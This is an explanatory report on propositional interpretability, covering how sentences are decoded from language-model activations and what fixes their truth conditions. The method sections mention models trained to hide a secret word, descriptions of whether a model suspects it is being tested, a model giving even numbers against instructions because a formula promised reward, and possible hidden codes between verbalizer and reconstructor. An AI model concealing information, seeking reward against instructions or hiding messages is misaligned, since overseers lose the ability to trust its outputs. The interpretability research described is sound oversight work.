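# What fixes the content of propositions decoded from a model's internal states

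## The internal state, the sentence decoded from it, and its content

Propositional interpretability is the attempt to find out what an artificial intelligence system believes, wants or supposes by examining its internal states, and to express the findings as whole sentences. It is part of interpretability research, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. For example, a researcher might conclude from a language model's internal numbers that the model represents Greg as living in Italy. This conclusion raises two questions that are older than language models: what makes an internal state about Greg and Italy, and what must the world be like for that state to be accurate?

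### Activations and directions

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network then processes the tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In a large model, an activation can contain ten thousand numbers or more.

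A list of numbers also marks a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, which is why researchers talk about directions among activations. A direction is a list of numbers, *v*, as long as the activation *a*. To score how far *a* points along *v*, one multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results: *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ. For example, with the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the activation (2, 1, 5) scores 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2, and the activation (−1, 0, 5) scores −0.6. If the score is high when the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge and low otherwise, that is some reason to say that the direction represents the bridge. Researchers at Anthropic found such a direction in their model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

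Unlike a bridge, something of the form "the bridge is red" can be true or false, and some methods now aim at outputs of that form. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* mentions a method that uses probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from activations, to pick out "Greg" and "Italy" and then bind the two into the formula LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

### Vehicle, decoded sentence and content

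Suppose a model has read a paragraph about where some friends live, and a method of this kind outputs LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The vehicle is the internal state that represents the content, here some pattern in the activations at a particular layer. The decoded sentence is the string the method outputs, whether a formula or the English words "Greg lives in Italy". The content is what the vehicle represents as true, namely that Greg lives in Italy.

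People easily confuse the vehicle, the decoded sentence and the content, because the only convenient way to state the content is to use a sentence, usually the one the tool has just output. But the three are distinct. A tool built by French researchers might output "Greg vit en Italie" for the same vehicle, with no change in the content. A second model, trained from scratch, might represent the same content with a quite different direction. The vehicle might also only track whether the names "Greg" and "Italy" occur close together in the text, in which case the decoded sentence has a content that the vehicle lacks. To say that a method has decoded a vehicle correctly is therefore to claim that the vehicle and the sentence have the same content.

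### Propositions, truth conditions and attitudes

Philosophers call a content that can be true or false a proposition, but they disagree about what propositions are. Crawford's *Propositions* (2005) surveys the main accounts, some of which say that propositions have parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* describes a proposition of this kind as a complex thing made up mostly of the meanings of the expressions in a sentence, arranged much as the words are. For "Greg lives in Italy", the constituents would be Greg, Italy and the relation of living in. Their order matters, because "Italy lives in Greg" would express a different proposition. Followers of Bertrand Russell take the constituents to be the man and the country themselves, while followers of Gottlob Frege take them to be concepts of the man and the country. On the Fregean view, thinking of Greg as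 "the new neighbour" would give a different proposition, even if Greg is the new neighbour.

On the rival account, propositions have no parts. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the proposition that Greg lives in Italy is the set of possible worlds in which he lives there. The accounts differ on sentences such as "Greg lives in Italy, and either it is raining in Peru or it is not". This sentence is true in exactly the same worlds as "Greg lives in Italy", so the two express one proposition on the possible-worlds account but two on the structured account. Anyone counting a model's beliefs would therefore get different totals depending on the account.

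A truth condition is how the world must be for a given content to be true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a proposition has its truth condition essentially: the proposition that the earth moves could not have been true under any other condition. But a sentence could have had a different truth condition, since the words "the earth moves" might have expressed the proposition that snow is white if English had developed otherwise. Any looseness about truth conditions therefore lies in the link between a proposition and the sentence or vehicle that expresses it.

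An attitude is the way a system holds a content, such as believing it, wanting it or supposing it for the sake of a story. A model continuing a novel may carry the content that Greg lives in Italy without believing it of anyone. A belief is true if the world is as the belief represents it, whereas a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be that way. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A model in which the concept of war is active may believe that a war is going on, or it may be trying to start one.

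### Chalmers's thought log

In a January 2025 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers built a research programme on these notions. People explain one another's actions by what they believe and want, and he expects explanations of AI systems to need the same vocabulary. He asks researchers to work out a system's attitudes from the computational facts about it and the relevant facts about its surroundings. The computational facts include its structure, activations, inputs, outputs and weights (the numbers set by training). He does not require the system to have a mind. A thermostat has a goal and a representation of the temperature in some thin sense, which is enough for many purposes. In his later talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he speaks of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires".

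He sets a concrete challenge that he calls thought logging. One system would use the computational facts about another to produce a thought log, which is a running record of the other system's attitudes and their contents. His example is a system playing chess. "Qf8" is chess notation for moving the queen to the square f8, and a credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1.

The log has four lines. The first gives the system's goal, "I win this game of chess". The second gives a judgement that the system holds with a credence of 0.8, "If I move Qf8, I will win". The third gives a new goal, "I move Qf8". The fourth has the same wording as the third, but it records the system's action in making the move, not an attitude.

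Chalmers admits that a complete log is unattainable, since anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or the moon is cheese, and so on without end. He suggests logging only the currently active attitudes or the most significant ones, or letting a user search for those that meet some criterion. Fuller versions might add the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms behind it. He grants that no broad and reliable technique for any of this exists yet. The paper is a draft, with footnotes marking passages still to be added. The Decoder was still reproducing the same sample log in March 2026.

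The programme faces two objections. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for matching internal states to beliefs and desires are too fragile to use alone and should be combined with severe tests of behaviour in many settings. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, raises the possibility that several incompatible sets of attitudes fit a system equally well. There would then be no unique sequence for the log to recover, and its entries would depend on the interpreter's prior choices. This second objection applies only if a system's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation ascribes to it, and the abstract offers giving up that assumption as one way out.

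### What Lewis's format has and the sample log lacks

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. The answer was to consist of entries in a fixed form. In each, Karl believes or desires, to a degree *d* and at a time *t*, "the proposition expressed, in context *c*, by the sentence", followed by a sentence of Karl's language or of ours.

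Lewis took this form to involve two relations. Karl is related to a proposition, to degree *d* and at time *t*, and the proposition is related, in context *c*, to the sentence that the interpreter uses to specify the content of Karl's attitude. Lewis thought propositions harmless enough, but he credited W. V. Quine with pointing out that it is a mistake to assume that our relations to them are determinate and need no explanation.

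He also left open how much a truth condition covers. It might give the sentence's truth value only in the actual situation, also in situations not too far from the actual one, or in every possible world. The narrowest option would be nearly useless for interpreting a model, because all true sentences would have the same truth condition. If Greg does live in Italy, for example, "Greg lives in Italy" would have the same truth condition as "Paris is in France".

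Chalmers quotes Lewis's format and comments on its restriction to belief and desire, its use of degrees and the choice of language. He does not comment on the context, *c*, and his sample log has no place for it. The order of the lines stands in for the time, and the second line includes a degree. But every line contains the word "I", and the first also contains "this game", so a reader who did not know which system the log covered could not tell from the first line who has to win which game.

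The omission does little harm here, because any reader of the log will take "I" to mean the system under study and "this game" to mean the game it is playing.

### Character and content

Kaplan (1989), in *Demonstratives*, explains why such gaps are easy to fill. He distinguishes a sentence's conventional meaning from what a speaker says by uttering it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals*, John and Mary each utter "I am hungry". They use the same words with the same conventional meaning, but John says that John is hungry and Mary says that Mary is hungry.

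Kaplan calls the conventional meaning the character of the sentence, and what the speaker says with it the content. A character is a function from contexts to contents: give it a context, which includes a speaker, a time and a place, and it returns a content. The content of a sentence is in turn a function from circumstances to truth values, where a circumstance is roughly a possible world at a time. For "I am hungry", the character returns, in a context with John as speaker, the content that is true in a circumstance if and only if John is hungry there. Take just two circumstances:

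| | John hungry, Mary not | Mary hungry, John not |
|---|---|---|
| **Context: John speaks** | true | false |
| **Context: Mary speaks** | false | true |

Each row is a content, and the table as a whole is the character. (The functions are a convenient representation, as Kaplan notes. Two distinct contents that are true in all the same circumstances would come out as one function, which is the disagreement about structured propositions again.)

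Contexts and circumstances have to be kept separate because they have different roles. When someone says "I wish I were not speaking now", the context determines which person "I" refers to and which time "now" refers to. The wish is about circumstances in which that person is silent at that time, and nobody has to be uttering the sentence in them.

This scheme still leaves some choices open. Kaplan's example is "I am writing", which he imagines himself using at ten in the morning on 26 March 1977. We can include that time in the content, or we can leave the content neutral about time, so that it is true at some times and false at others. "It is raining" seems to be neutral about place as well, so someone who read only that sentence in a log would have to find out where it was raining.

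The word "I" refers by rule to whoever is speaking or writing, so the rule identifies which fact about the context to look up. Contextualists, as this report uses the name, hold that language generally depends on context and that most words have no such rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Context-Sensitivity* gives the example "Anna is ready", which nobody can judge true or false without knowing what she is meant to be ready for. The truth of "Greg lives in Italy" may also depend on context, though less obviously. Suppose Greg keeps a flat in Milan and pays his taxes there, but spends ten months of the year on a ship. A tax inspector may well count the sentence as true, while a friend deciding where to send a birthday present may count it as false.

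If contextualists are right about such cases, *c* has to include not only a speaker, a time and a place but also the purposes that the words serve. It is unclear whose purposes those would be when an automated tool outputs the words and nobody is using them to tell anyone anything. Candidates include the researcher who reads the log, the user who is talking to the model, and the people who wrote the model's training text.

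Chalmers answers many objections at the end of his paper, but not contextualism. The closest one he answers is externalism, the view that what a state represents depends partly on the system's environment. On this view, a thinker's thoughts about water are about H₂O only if the thinker has the right connection to H₂O. One of his replies is that a log could often replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". That may well be enough for his purpose, but "here" is one of Kaplan's context-dependent words, so the description picks out different liquids in different places. It is more like a character than a content, and it too yields a truth condition only once someone supplies a context.

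Someone who finds "Greg lives in Italy" in a thought log has two questions to answer. The first is whether the method decoded the right sentence for the internal state. If it did, the second is what determines how the world must be for that sentence to be true.

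## How sentences are decoded from activations, and where their wording comes from

An activation is a list of numbers, so the words of a decoded sentence must come from elsewhere. In older methods, researchers write a set of formulas in advance and test which ones fit, while in newer methods a second language model writes the sentence. Either way, researchers need something to check the words against, and what they choose limits what a good score can show.

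### Probes in miniature worlds

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether the activations of two language models, BART and T5, represent the whole situation a text describes, including unstated consequences of events. They used texts from two miniature worlds. In Alchemy, people pour, mix and drain coloured liquids in a row of beakers. In TextWorld, the player of a text adventure opens chests and picks up keys. If a chest contains only a key and the player takes it, the chest is then empty, even if no sentence mentions this.

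Li and colleagues wrote every possible fact as a formula, such as contains(chest, key), and trained a probe to label each formula true, false or unknown. They translated the formula into a plain English sentence, ran it through the language model and averaged the resulting activations. They also averaged the activations for the words in the story that mention the chest and the key. The probe, a linear classifier that can do little more than multiply and add, then compared the two averages and output a label. They argue that such a simple classifier could not work out the situation from the wording of the text, and that the language model must already have done so.

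With T5, the probe got every fact about a situation right in 53.8% of TextWorld cases and 14.3% of Alchemy cases. Assuming nothing had changed since the start of the text was right in 9.7% and 0% of cases. For individual objects, the probe was right 96.9% and 75.5% of the time, though simple guessing rules already reach 81.8% and 62.7%.

Li and colleagues got stronger evidence from an intervention. They took one text in which someone empties the first beaker and another in which someone empties the second, then copied the second beaker's activations from the second text into those of the first text. Given this combined set, which no actual text had produced, T5 wrote instructions that made sense with both beakers empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unaltered texts.

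Any one activation holds only a limited amount of information about a situation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that probing a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, revealed no consistent record of the overall state of a set of boxes in the final token's activation. This fits Li and colleagues' results in Alchemy. They could decode facts about a beaker from the activations for words describing that beaker, but hardly at all from the activations for words describing the others.

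In these experiments, the dataset or the game engine stipulated what each formula meant. The formula has-2-green(beaker 1) is true if and only if the annotation for that step puts two units of green liquid in the first beaker, so no one had to decide whether a beaker with a green film at the bottom counts as empty. The probe is correct when its label matches the stipulated one.

### From a name and a country to LivesIn(Greg, Italy)

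Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, assembled formulas from parts instead of testing them one at a time. Their miniature world contains names, countries, occupations and foods, and the relations LivesIn, WorksAs and LikesToEat. For each text, they put six random facts about two people into a template to produce sentences such as "Carol lives in Italy". GPT-3.5-turbo then rewrote these sentences as a short story and translated it into Spanish. They studied the language model Tulu-2-13b, whose activations each contain 5,120 numbers.

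The method starts with a separate probe for each kind of word. For the country probe, Feng and colleagues average the activations for each country in the template texts and subtract the average over all countries, which leaves one direction per country. The probe then scores each activation in a new text along each direction and outputs the country with the highest score, or nothing if no score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 5, for example, the activation for "Italy" might score 9 for Italy and 2 for Peru, while the activation for "lives" might score 1 for both. The name probe works the same way.

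If the text is about two people, the probes might find Greg, Laura, Italy and Peru, and it remains to work out who lives where. Feng and Steinhardt had earlier found that the activation for such a word is roughly a sum of two parts:

activation for "Greg" = *f*(Greg) + *b*₁

activation for "Italy" = *g*(Italy) + *c*₁

*f*(Greg) depends on the name, and *g*(Italy) depends on the country. *b*₁ and *c*₁ mark a name and a country as belonging together, whatever the name and country are. Here they link Greg to Italy, while *b*₂ and *c*₂ link Laura to Peru. If researchers swap *b*₁ and *b*₂, the model answers that Greg lives in Peru.

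The tickets occupy a small set of directions that Feng and colleagues call the binding subspace. To find it, they first erase the tickets by moving both names to the midpoint between *b*₁ and *b*₂, and both countries to the midpoint between *c*₁ and *c*₂. When asked where each person lives, the model then gives the correct country a probability of about 0.5, no better than chance. Next, they add a vector *x* to the activation for one name and a vector *y* to the activation for its country, and subtract the same vectors from the other pair. The resulting probability of a correct answer is *F*(*x*, *y*). The second derivative of *F*, taken once with respect to *x* and once with respect to *y*, shows which pairs of directions restore the binding when both are added, and the 50 strongest dimensions are enough.

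For each country in the text, the method picks the name whose activation is most similar to the country's within this subspace. If Greg's activation is the most similar to Italy's, the method outputs LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

Feng and colleagues tested whether the vehicle only tracks which names occur close together in the text. They used a sentence of the form "Greg and Laura live in Peru and Italy respectively", where Laura's name is nearer to Peru than Greg's is. The activations still grouped by person. However, the subspace also partly reflects word order, and with three people in the text, the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second from the third.

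The table gives the share of texts for which all six facts were correct, first with the probes and then when Feng and colleagues asked the model directly.

| | Templates | Stories | Spanish stories | Templates after "Always answer the opposite" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probes** | 97% | 55% | 26% | 98% |
| **Asking the model** | 100% | 93% | 40% | 7% |

Asking the model ordinarily works better than probing it. But when an instruction to give the opposite answer comes before the text, the model's answers go wrong while the probes' output hardly changes. Feng and colleagues conclude that the model still represents the text accurately, even though its answers don't reflect this. "Accurately" here means that the representation matches the six facts from which the text was made, so the result shows that the decoded formulas track what the text states. The probes don't show what attitude the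 model takes to those facts.

The researchers chose all the words in the output, and the method has no probe for the relation "lives in". Countries occur in only one relation in this world, so the method writes LivesIn whenever it pairs a name with a country. Given "Greg detests Italy", it would presumably also output LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

Feng and colleagues describe the country as each person's "country of origin", although the formula is LivesIn. The two differ for every emigrant, but the difference doesn't affect which formulas count as correct, because a formula is correct if it is on the list from which the text was generated. One story begins "Carol lived in the picturesque countryside of Italy", in the past tense, and the right answer is still LivesIn(Carol, Italy). The data could not include an unclear case, such as a man named Greg who has a flat in Milan but spends ten months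 a year at sea, because GPT-3.5-turbo writes each story to fit facts that are already settled.

### Activation oracles

A fixed stock of formulas is of little use to someone who does not know what to look for. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer free-form questions about activations. An oracle of this kind is a copy of the model under study that has had some further training. To use it, researchers run the original model on a text and save some of its activations. They then write a prompt for the oracle that contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and a placeholder token for each saved activation. After the oracle's second layer, they add the saved activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the placeholder:

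*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*, so the formula rescales *v* to the length of *h* without changing its direction. The oracle then generates an answer as any language model would.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some examples ask about instructions given to the original model, such as what tone it was supposed to adopt. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, including whether a statement is true. The rest require the oracle to produce the words just before or just after the saved activations. The wording of an answer therefore comes partly from the person asking, partly from the training examples and partly from the English the oracle had already learned. In nearly every case, training checks the answer against a fact about the text the activations came from.

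This leads to a problem researchers call text inversion. Suppose a model reads about Greg's flat in Milan and his months on the ship, and someone asks the oracle whether Greg lives in Italy. The oracle might recover the text from the activations, apply its own understanding of "lives in" and answer yes. But the original model might have represented only the flat and the ship, and nothing more about where Greg lives.

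To avoid this problem, Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on information absent from the text. Some of their target models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. An oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best rival method that uses the model's internals. They also trained models on invented biographies, gave them only a sentence of the form "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle questions such as what this person's favourite food is. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. So oracles can do more than invert text, though not reliably. But even when an oracle correctly answers that the person's favourite food is pizza, the words "favourite food" come from the question, and the activation accounts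 for at most "pizza".

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix two further faults in the oracles' answers, which are often vague and often contain invented details. Vagueness matters for the question of content because a sufficiently generic answer would be true of almost any activation. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, cite tests by Jakkli and colleagues in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

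Bauer and colleagues blame part of this on the training questions. An older model, o1, had written many of them about the details of complicated instructions, which the activations may not contain, so an oracle could do well by guessing. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write new questions about the later part of a model's reasoning, which the oracle had to answer from activations in the earlier part. With this and other changes, the score on their own benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where guessing scores 0. They report that the improved oracles still often invent details.

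The way a question is put also strongly affects the answer. Torrielli and colleagues compared free answers on the secret-word task with answers chosen from a list of 20 candidate words. The list raised accuracy for all four oracles they tested, and more than doubled it in the best case. They attribute this to generic words such as "secret", which take probability away from the hidden word in free text. They also found an oracle's stated confidence useless. With a model that was hiding the word "blue", one oracle reported 100% confidence for both a right and a wrong answer. Asking twenty times and counting how often the same answer came back was more informative, at 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

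An oracle can also omit content that the model has, so an omission doesn't show that the content is absent. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from models that were each hiding a particular word. In the clearest case, these oracles named the word 35% of the time, although linear probes could still find it inside them. An oracle trained on the original, unmodified model named it 94% of the time. The difference was much smaller for models that had learned to refuse all hints.

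### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles are trained on questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduces a way to train a reader without known answers, by checking its descriptions against the activation itself.

An autoencoder of this kind has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer, *V*, receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, *R*, receives only the description and outputs a list of numbers. The aim of training is to make that list as close as possible to the original activation *h*, which means minimising the loss

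*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

over activations from a large body of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 − *L*/*L*₀, where *L*₀ is the loss from always guessing the average activation. For example, if guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the autoencoder gives 0.15, the fraction is 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by regression on the descriptions it receives. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller reconstruction errors more likely. A penalty also discourages large departures from its earlier way of writing.

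The decoded sentences are in readable English because of a preliminary training stage, since nothing in the loss requires it. Without that stage, a copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore showed Claude Opus 4.5 many texts that break off partway and asked it what a language model must be "thinking about" where each text stops. For a passage on Korean history that broke off after "the Annals of the Jos", Opus 4.5 wrote, among other things, that the dynasty's name was incomplete and that the style was that of a formal chronicle. The researchers then trained the two copies on pairs of activations and summaries.

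Opus 4.5 received only the text, not the activations, so its summaries are guesses about what another model would be processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, which they did not study closely. The finished verbalizer still writes in the style of the summaries, in short paragraphs with bold headings.

After the preliminary stage, the autoencoders explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Training on reconstruction raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions also became more informative on five tests in which the researchers could anticipate what an activation would contain, though some gains were small. For example, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification test.

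Many of the specific statements in the descriptions are false. For example, the verbalizer described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a source called the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, which it did not. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names and quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

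All of these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. The method is interesting because it also produces claims about what the model is planning or assuming, or whether it suspects it is being tested, and there is no record to check those against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to support some of these claims by intervening on the model.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its usual second line ends in "rabbit", and the description of the activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break. About half the time, the model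 changed its rhyme as intended, for example to "a ferocious mouse". Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description, the model did not change its rhyme.

An edit of this kind might just make the model more likely to write the word "mouse". A different experiment avoids that problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a formula in the instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activation to match. The model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random change. Neither edited word appears in the answer, so the edit seems to have changed something the model uses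 to choose the number. However, small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers even without any edit to the activation.

A description can lead to a real discovery even when its wording is only one of several that fit the internal state. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions indicated that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. The internal state might represent that the user's first language is Russian, that the prompt is a translation from Russian, or only that a Russian reply comes next. All three would usually have been true together in the faulty examples.

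### What a good reconstruction shows

Suppose the verbalizer and the reconstructor both exchanged the names "Greg" and "Laura" throughout. The verbalizer would write "Laura lives in Italy" for an activation about Greg, the reconstructor would treat the sentence as one about Greg, and the loss would be exactly the same as before. This holds for any rewriting *p* of the descriptions that can be undone. If *V*′(*h*) = *p*(*V*(*h*)) and *R*′(*t*) = *R*(*p*⁻¹(*t*)) for every description *t*, then

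*R*′(*V*′(*h*)) = *R*(*p*⁻¹(*p*(*V*(*h*)))) = *R*(*V*(*h*)).

A low loss shows that the two copies use the words in the same way, but that may not be the way a human reader would assume. Something like this happened in early experiments without the preliminary summaries, where some verbalizers degenerated into garbled text while the variance explained kept rising.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the finished system by altering the descriptions before the reconstructor received them. Shuffling the paragraphs, paraphrasing them or translating them into French only slightly reduced the variance explained. This is good evidence against a code that depends on the order of the paragraphs or the choice between synonyms, since these changes would have destroyed such a code.

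However, paraphrase and translation would not reveal a shift in what a word covers. Suppose the two copies had come to use "lives in" for any close tie between a person and a country, such as residence, birth or citizenship. A paraphrase such as "Greg's home is in Italy", or the French "Greg vit en Italie", could then work as well for the reconstructor as the original. The copies are likely to share any such shift because they started from the same model, learned from the same summaries and trained together. A reconstructor built from an unrelated model would be a stricter check.

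The copies' common origin is also a reason for some confidence. The model learned English from human writing, so the copies start close to human usage, and the penalty on changes of style helps keep them there. A wholesale exchange of names is very unlikely. Smaller shifts are harder to rule out, because the resulting sentences would still read naturally.

The experiments with edited descriptions are better evidence on this point than the loss. In those experiments, a person changed the words according to their ordinary meaning, and at least some of the time the model's behaviour changed as one would expect from that meaning. But "rabbit" and "mouse" differ greatly in meaning, as do "reward" and "penalty". Changing "lives in Italy" to "owns a flat in Italy" would be a more demanding test, though researchers would first have to find a behaviour that depends on the difference.

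### Sentences and lists of concepts

A sentence also specifies who does what to whom, and an activation might supply the participants without their roles. Gurnee and colleagues proposed in 2026 that a small part of a model's activations serves as a workspace whose contents the model can put into words. They read this workspace with the J-lens, which assigns each word in the model's vocabulary the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to write it. The output is a list of the most active words, which might include "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive". The list would be the same whether the model plans to deceive the user or the user plans to deceive the model.

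Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether the workspace still contains the roles in some form that the list leaves out. They wrote sentences in which, for example, a doctor treats someone or someone treats the doctor, and varied the word order and construction so that position would not reveal the role. They trained linear probes to identify a person's role in three models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. The probes were nearly always right when given the full activation but close to chance when given only the workspace, where they did worse than probes on a randomly chosen part of the activation of the same size.

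Dawlah and colleagues also intervened in the workspace. In two of the three models, pushing an activation along a direction associated with a role changed whom the model named as doing the treating. But the push changed the underlying assignment of roles no more than control pushes of the same strength did. When they removed the ten most active workspace directions, only Gemma-3-27B-IT showed a loss specific to assigning roles. That model is both larger than Gemma-3-12B and trained to follow instructions, so the experiment can't show whether size or instruction training explains the difference.

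So the models represent who did what, but mostly outside the part that the J-lens reads. This agrees with the work of Feng and colleagues, who had to search the full activation for their binding subspace. Anyone who turned the lens's list of words into a sentence would be supplying the roles themselves.

A similar risk exists for natural language autoencoders, because a verbalizer writes English, and an English sentence with the verb "deceive" needs a subject and usually an object. If an activation contained the concepts without their roles, the verbalizer would still have to make one participant the subject. It may well get the roles right, since it receives the full activation, from which a probe can recover them. One could test this by swapping the subject and object in a description and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes. If the reconstruction hardly changed, the word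 order would be the verbalizer's own contribution.

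## The argument that a sentence does not fix a truth condition by itself

Even if a method outputs the right sentence for an internal state, with every participant in the right role, something still has to determine how the world must be for that sentence to be true. Charles Travis, a philosopher of language, has argued since the 1970s that the meaning of the words is not enough to determine this, even when context settles what words such as "I" and "here" refer to. In his view, the same words with the same meaning have different truth conditions on different occasions, and no rule in the meaning determines which conditions apply.

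### The painted leaves

Travis's best-known example is about a woman called Pia, whose Japanese maple has russet leaves. Pia thinks leaves should be green, so she paints them and remarks that they are green now. Travis counts this remark as true. A botanist friend then phones, looking for green leaves for a study of leaf chemistry. Pia answers that the leaves on her tree are green and that the botanist can have them. Travis counts her claim that the leaves are green as false this time, although the leaves have not changed.

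Hansen, in *Just What Is It That Makes Travis's Examples So Different, So Appealing?*, points out that Pia does not utter quite the same sentence twice, as the argument requires, because only her first remark contains the word "now". A common retelling avoids this problem. A photographer who wants green leaves for a picture asks Pia whether she has any, and she replies, "The leaves are green." She gives the same reply when the botanist asks later. Her first reply is true because painted leaves are good enough for the photographer, but her second is false because they are no use to the botanist.

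Travis (1996), in *Meaning's Role in Truth*, makes the same point with shape instead of colour. His example is "The ball is round", said of a squash ball as it rebounds. If the question is what shape squash balls take on when they rebound, the sentence is false, because the ball has flattened into an ovoid. But if the question comes from someone who has never watched squash and can see only a blur, the sentence is true, because a squash ball is a round sort of ball and not, for example, a very small rugby ball.

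According to Travis, such cases arise because "is round" is for describing things as round, and the concept of being round does not determine whether a ball's momentary shape counts as its shape. There are several reasonable views on that question. Travis argues that if the meaning of "is round" settled it, the phrase would no longer express the concept of being round. Even a squash ball at rest probably has a slight dent where the dot is, so whether it is round also depends on what one is prepared to count as round.

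### Searle's background

John Searle came to a similar conclusion in two essays, "Literal Meaning" (1978) and "The Background of Meaning" (1980). In the later essay he compares the orders "Cut the grass" and "Cut the cake". Someone who stabs the lawn with a knife has not obeyed the first order, and neither has someone who runs a lawnmower over the cake obeyed the second. Searle denies that "cut" has two meanings here. People know how lawns and cakes are usually cut, and this knowledge determines what counts as obeying. On a farm that sells turf in strips, a worker told to cut the grass might rightly slice it like a cake.

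"Literal Meaning" applies the same thought to a statement, "The cat is on the mat". The paper describes a cat and a mat arranged as a drawing of the sentence would show them, but drifting in outer space, far from any source of gravity. Neither is above the other, and the meaning of "on" does not determine whether the cat is on the mat. The sentence could still acquire a clear use there. If travellers in a spaceship saw pairs of cats and mats float past the window, always in one of two positions relative to their seats, they could use "The cat is on the mat" to report which position came next.

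Writing the missing assumption into the sentence, as in "the cat is on the mat in a gravitational field", still leaves some cases open. In another of Searle's examples, there is gravity, but wires hold up both the cat and the mat, so that the cat touches the mat without pressing on it. The longer sentence does not settle whether this cat is on the mat. A further clause about pressure would add new words, which depend on assumptions of their own. Searle concludes that nobody could write out all the assumptions. He calls them, together with the practical know-how that people bring to language, the background.

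This is a generalisation from a handful of cases, not a proof that the additions could never end. Many of Searle's cases are also exotic, and a critic may reply that words have no clear application in situations as strange as one where cats float. Travis's pairs are harder to dismiss, because choosing leaves for a photograph and choosing them for a laboratory are both ordinary, and in each case the sentence seems clearly true or clearly false.

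### What occasion-sensitivity is

Travis calls his thesis occasion-sensitivity. Davies, in *Communicating by doing something else*, defines it as the claim that the meaning of an expression is not a function from features of a context to the expression's "worldly" content. A worldly truth condition for "The leaves are green" would specify which leaves, in which states, make the sentence true. Davies contrasts this with a compositional truth condition, such as "'The leaves are green' is true if and only if the leaves are green." Anyone who knows how English combines "the leaves" with "are green" can derive that statement without deciding whether leaves painted green count as green.

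The formulas that probes output have the same gap. LivesIn(Greg, Italy) is true if and only if Greg lives in Italy, but this statement leaves open whether having a flat in Milan counts as living in Italy. Linguists who study how meanings combine can accept occasion-sensitivity because their theories mostly do not specify what counts as living somewhere or being green.

"Green" would be an indexical, like "I", if its meaning included a rule for which fact about the context to look up. As Hansen explains Travis's position, the correct understanding of words on an occasion is the one a reasonable judge would reach, and no finite list of contextual features can replace that judgement. Davies notes that a list pairing every past use of "green" with a content would only summarise how people had used the word, whereas a meaning is supposed to guide them in using it.

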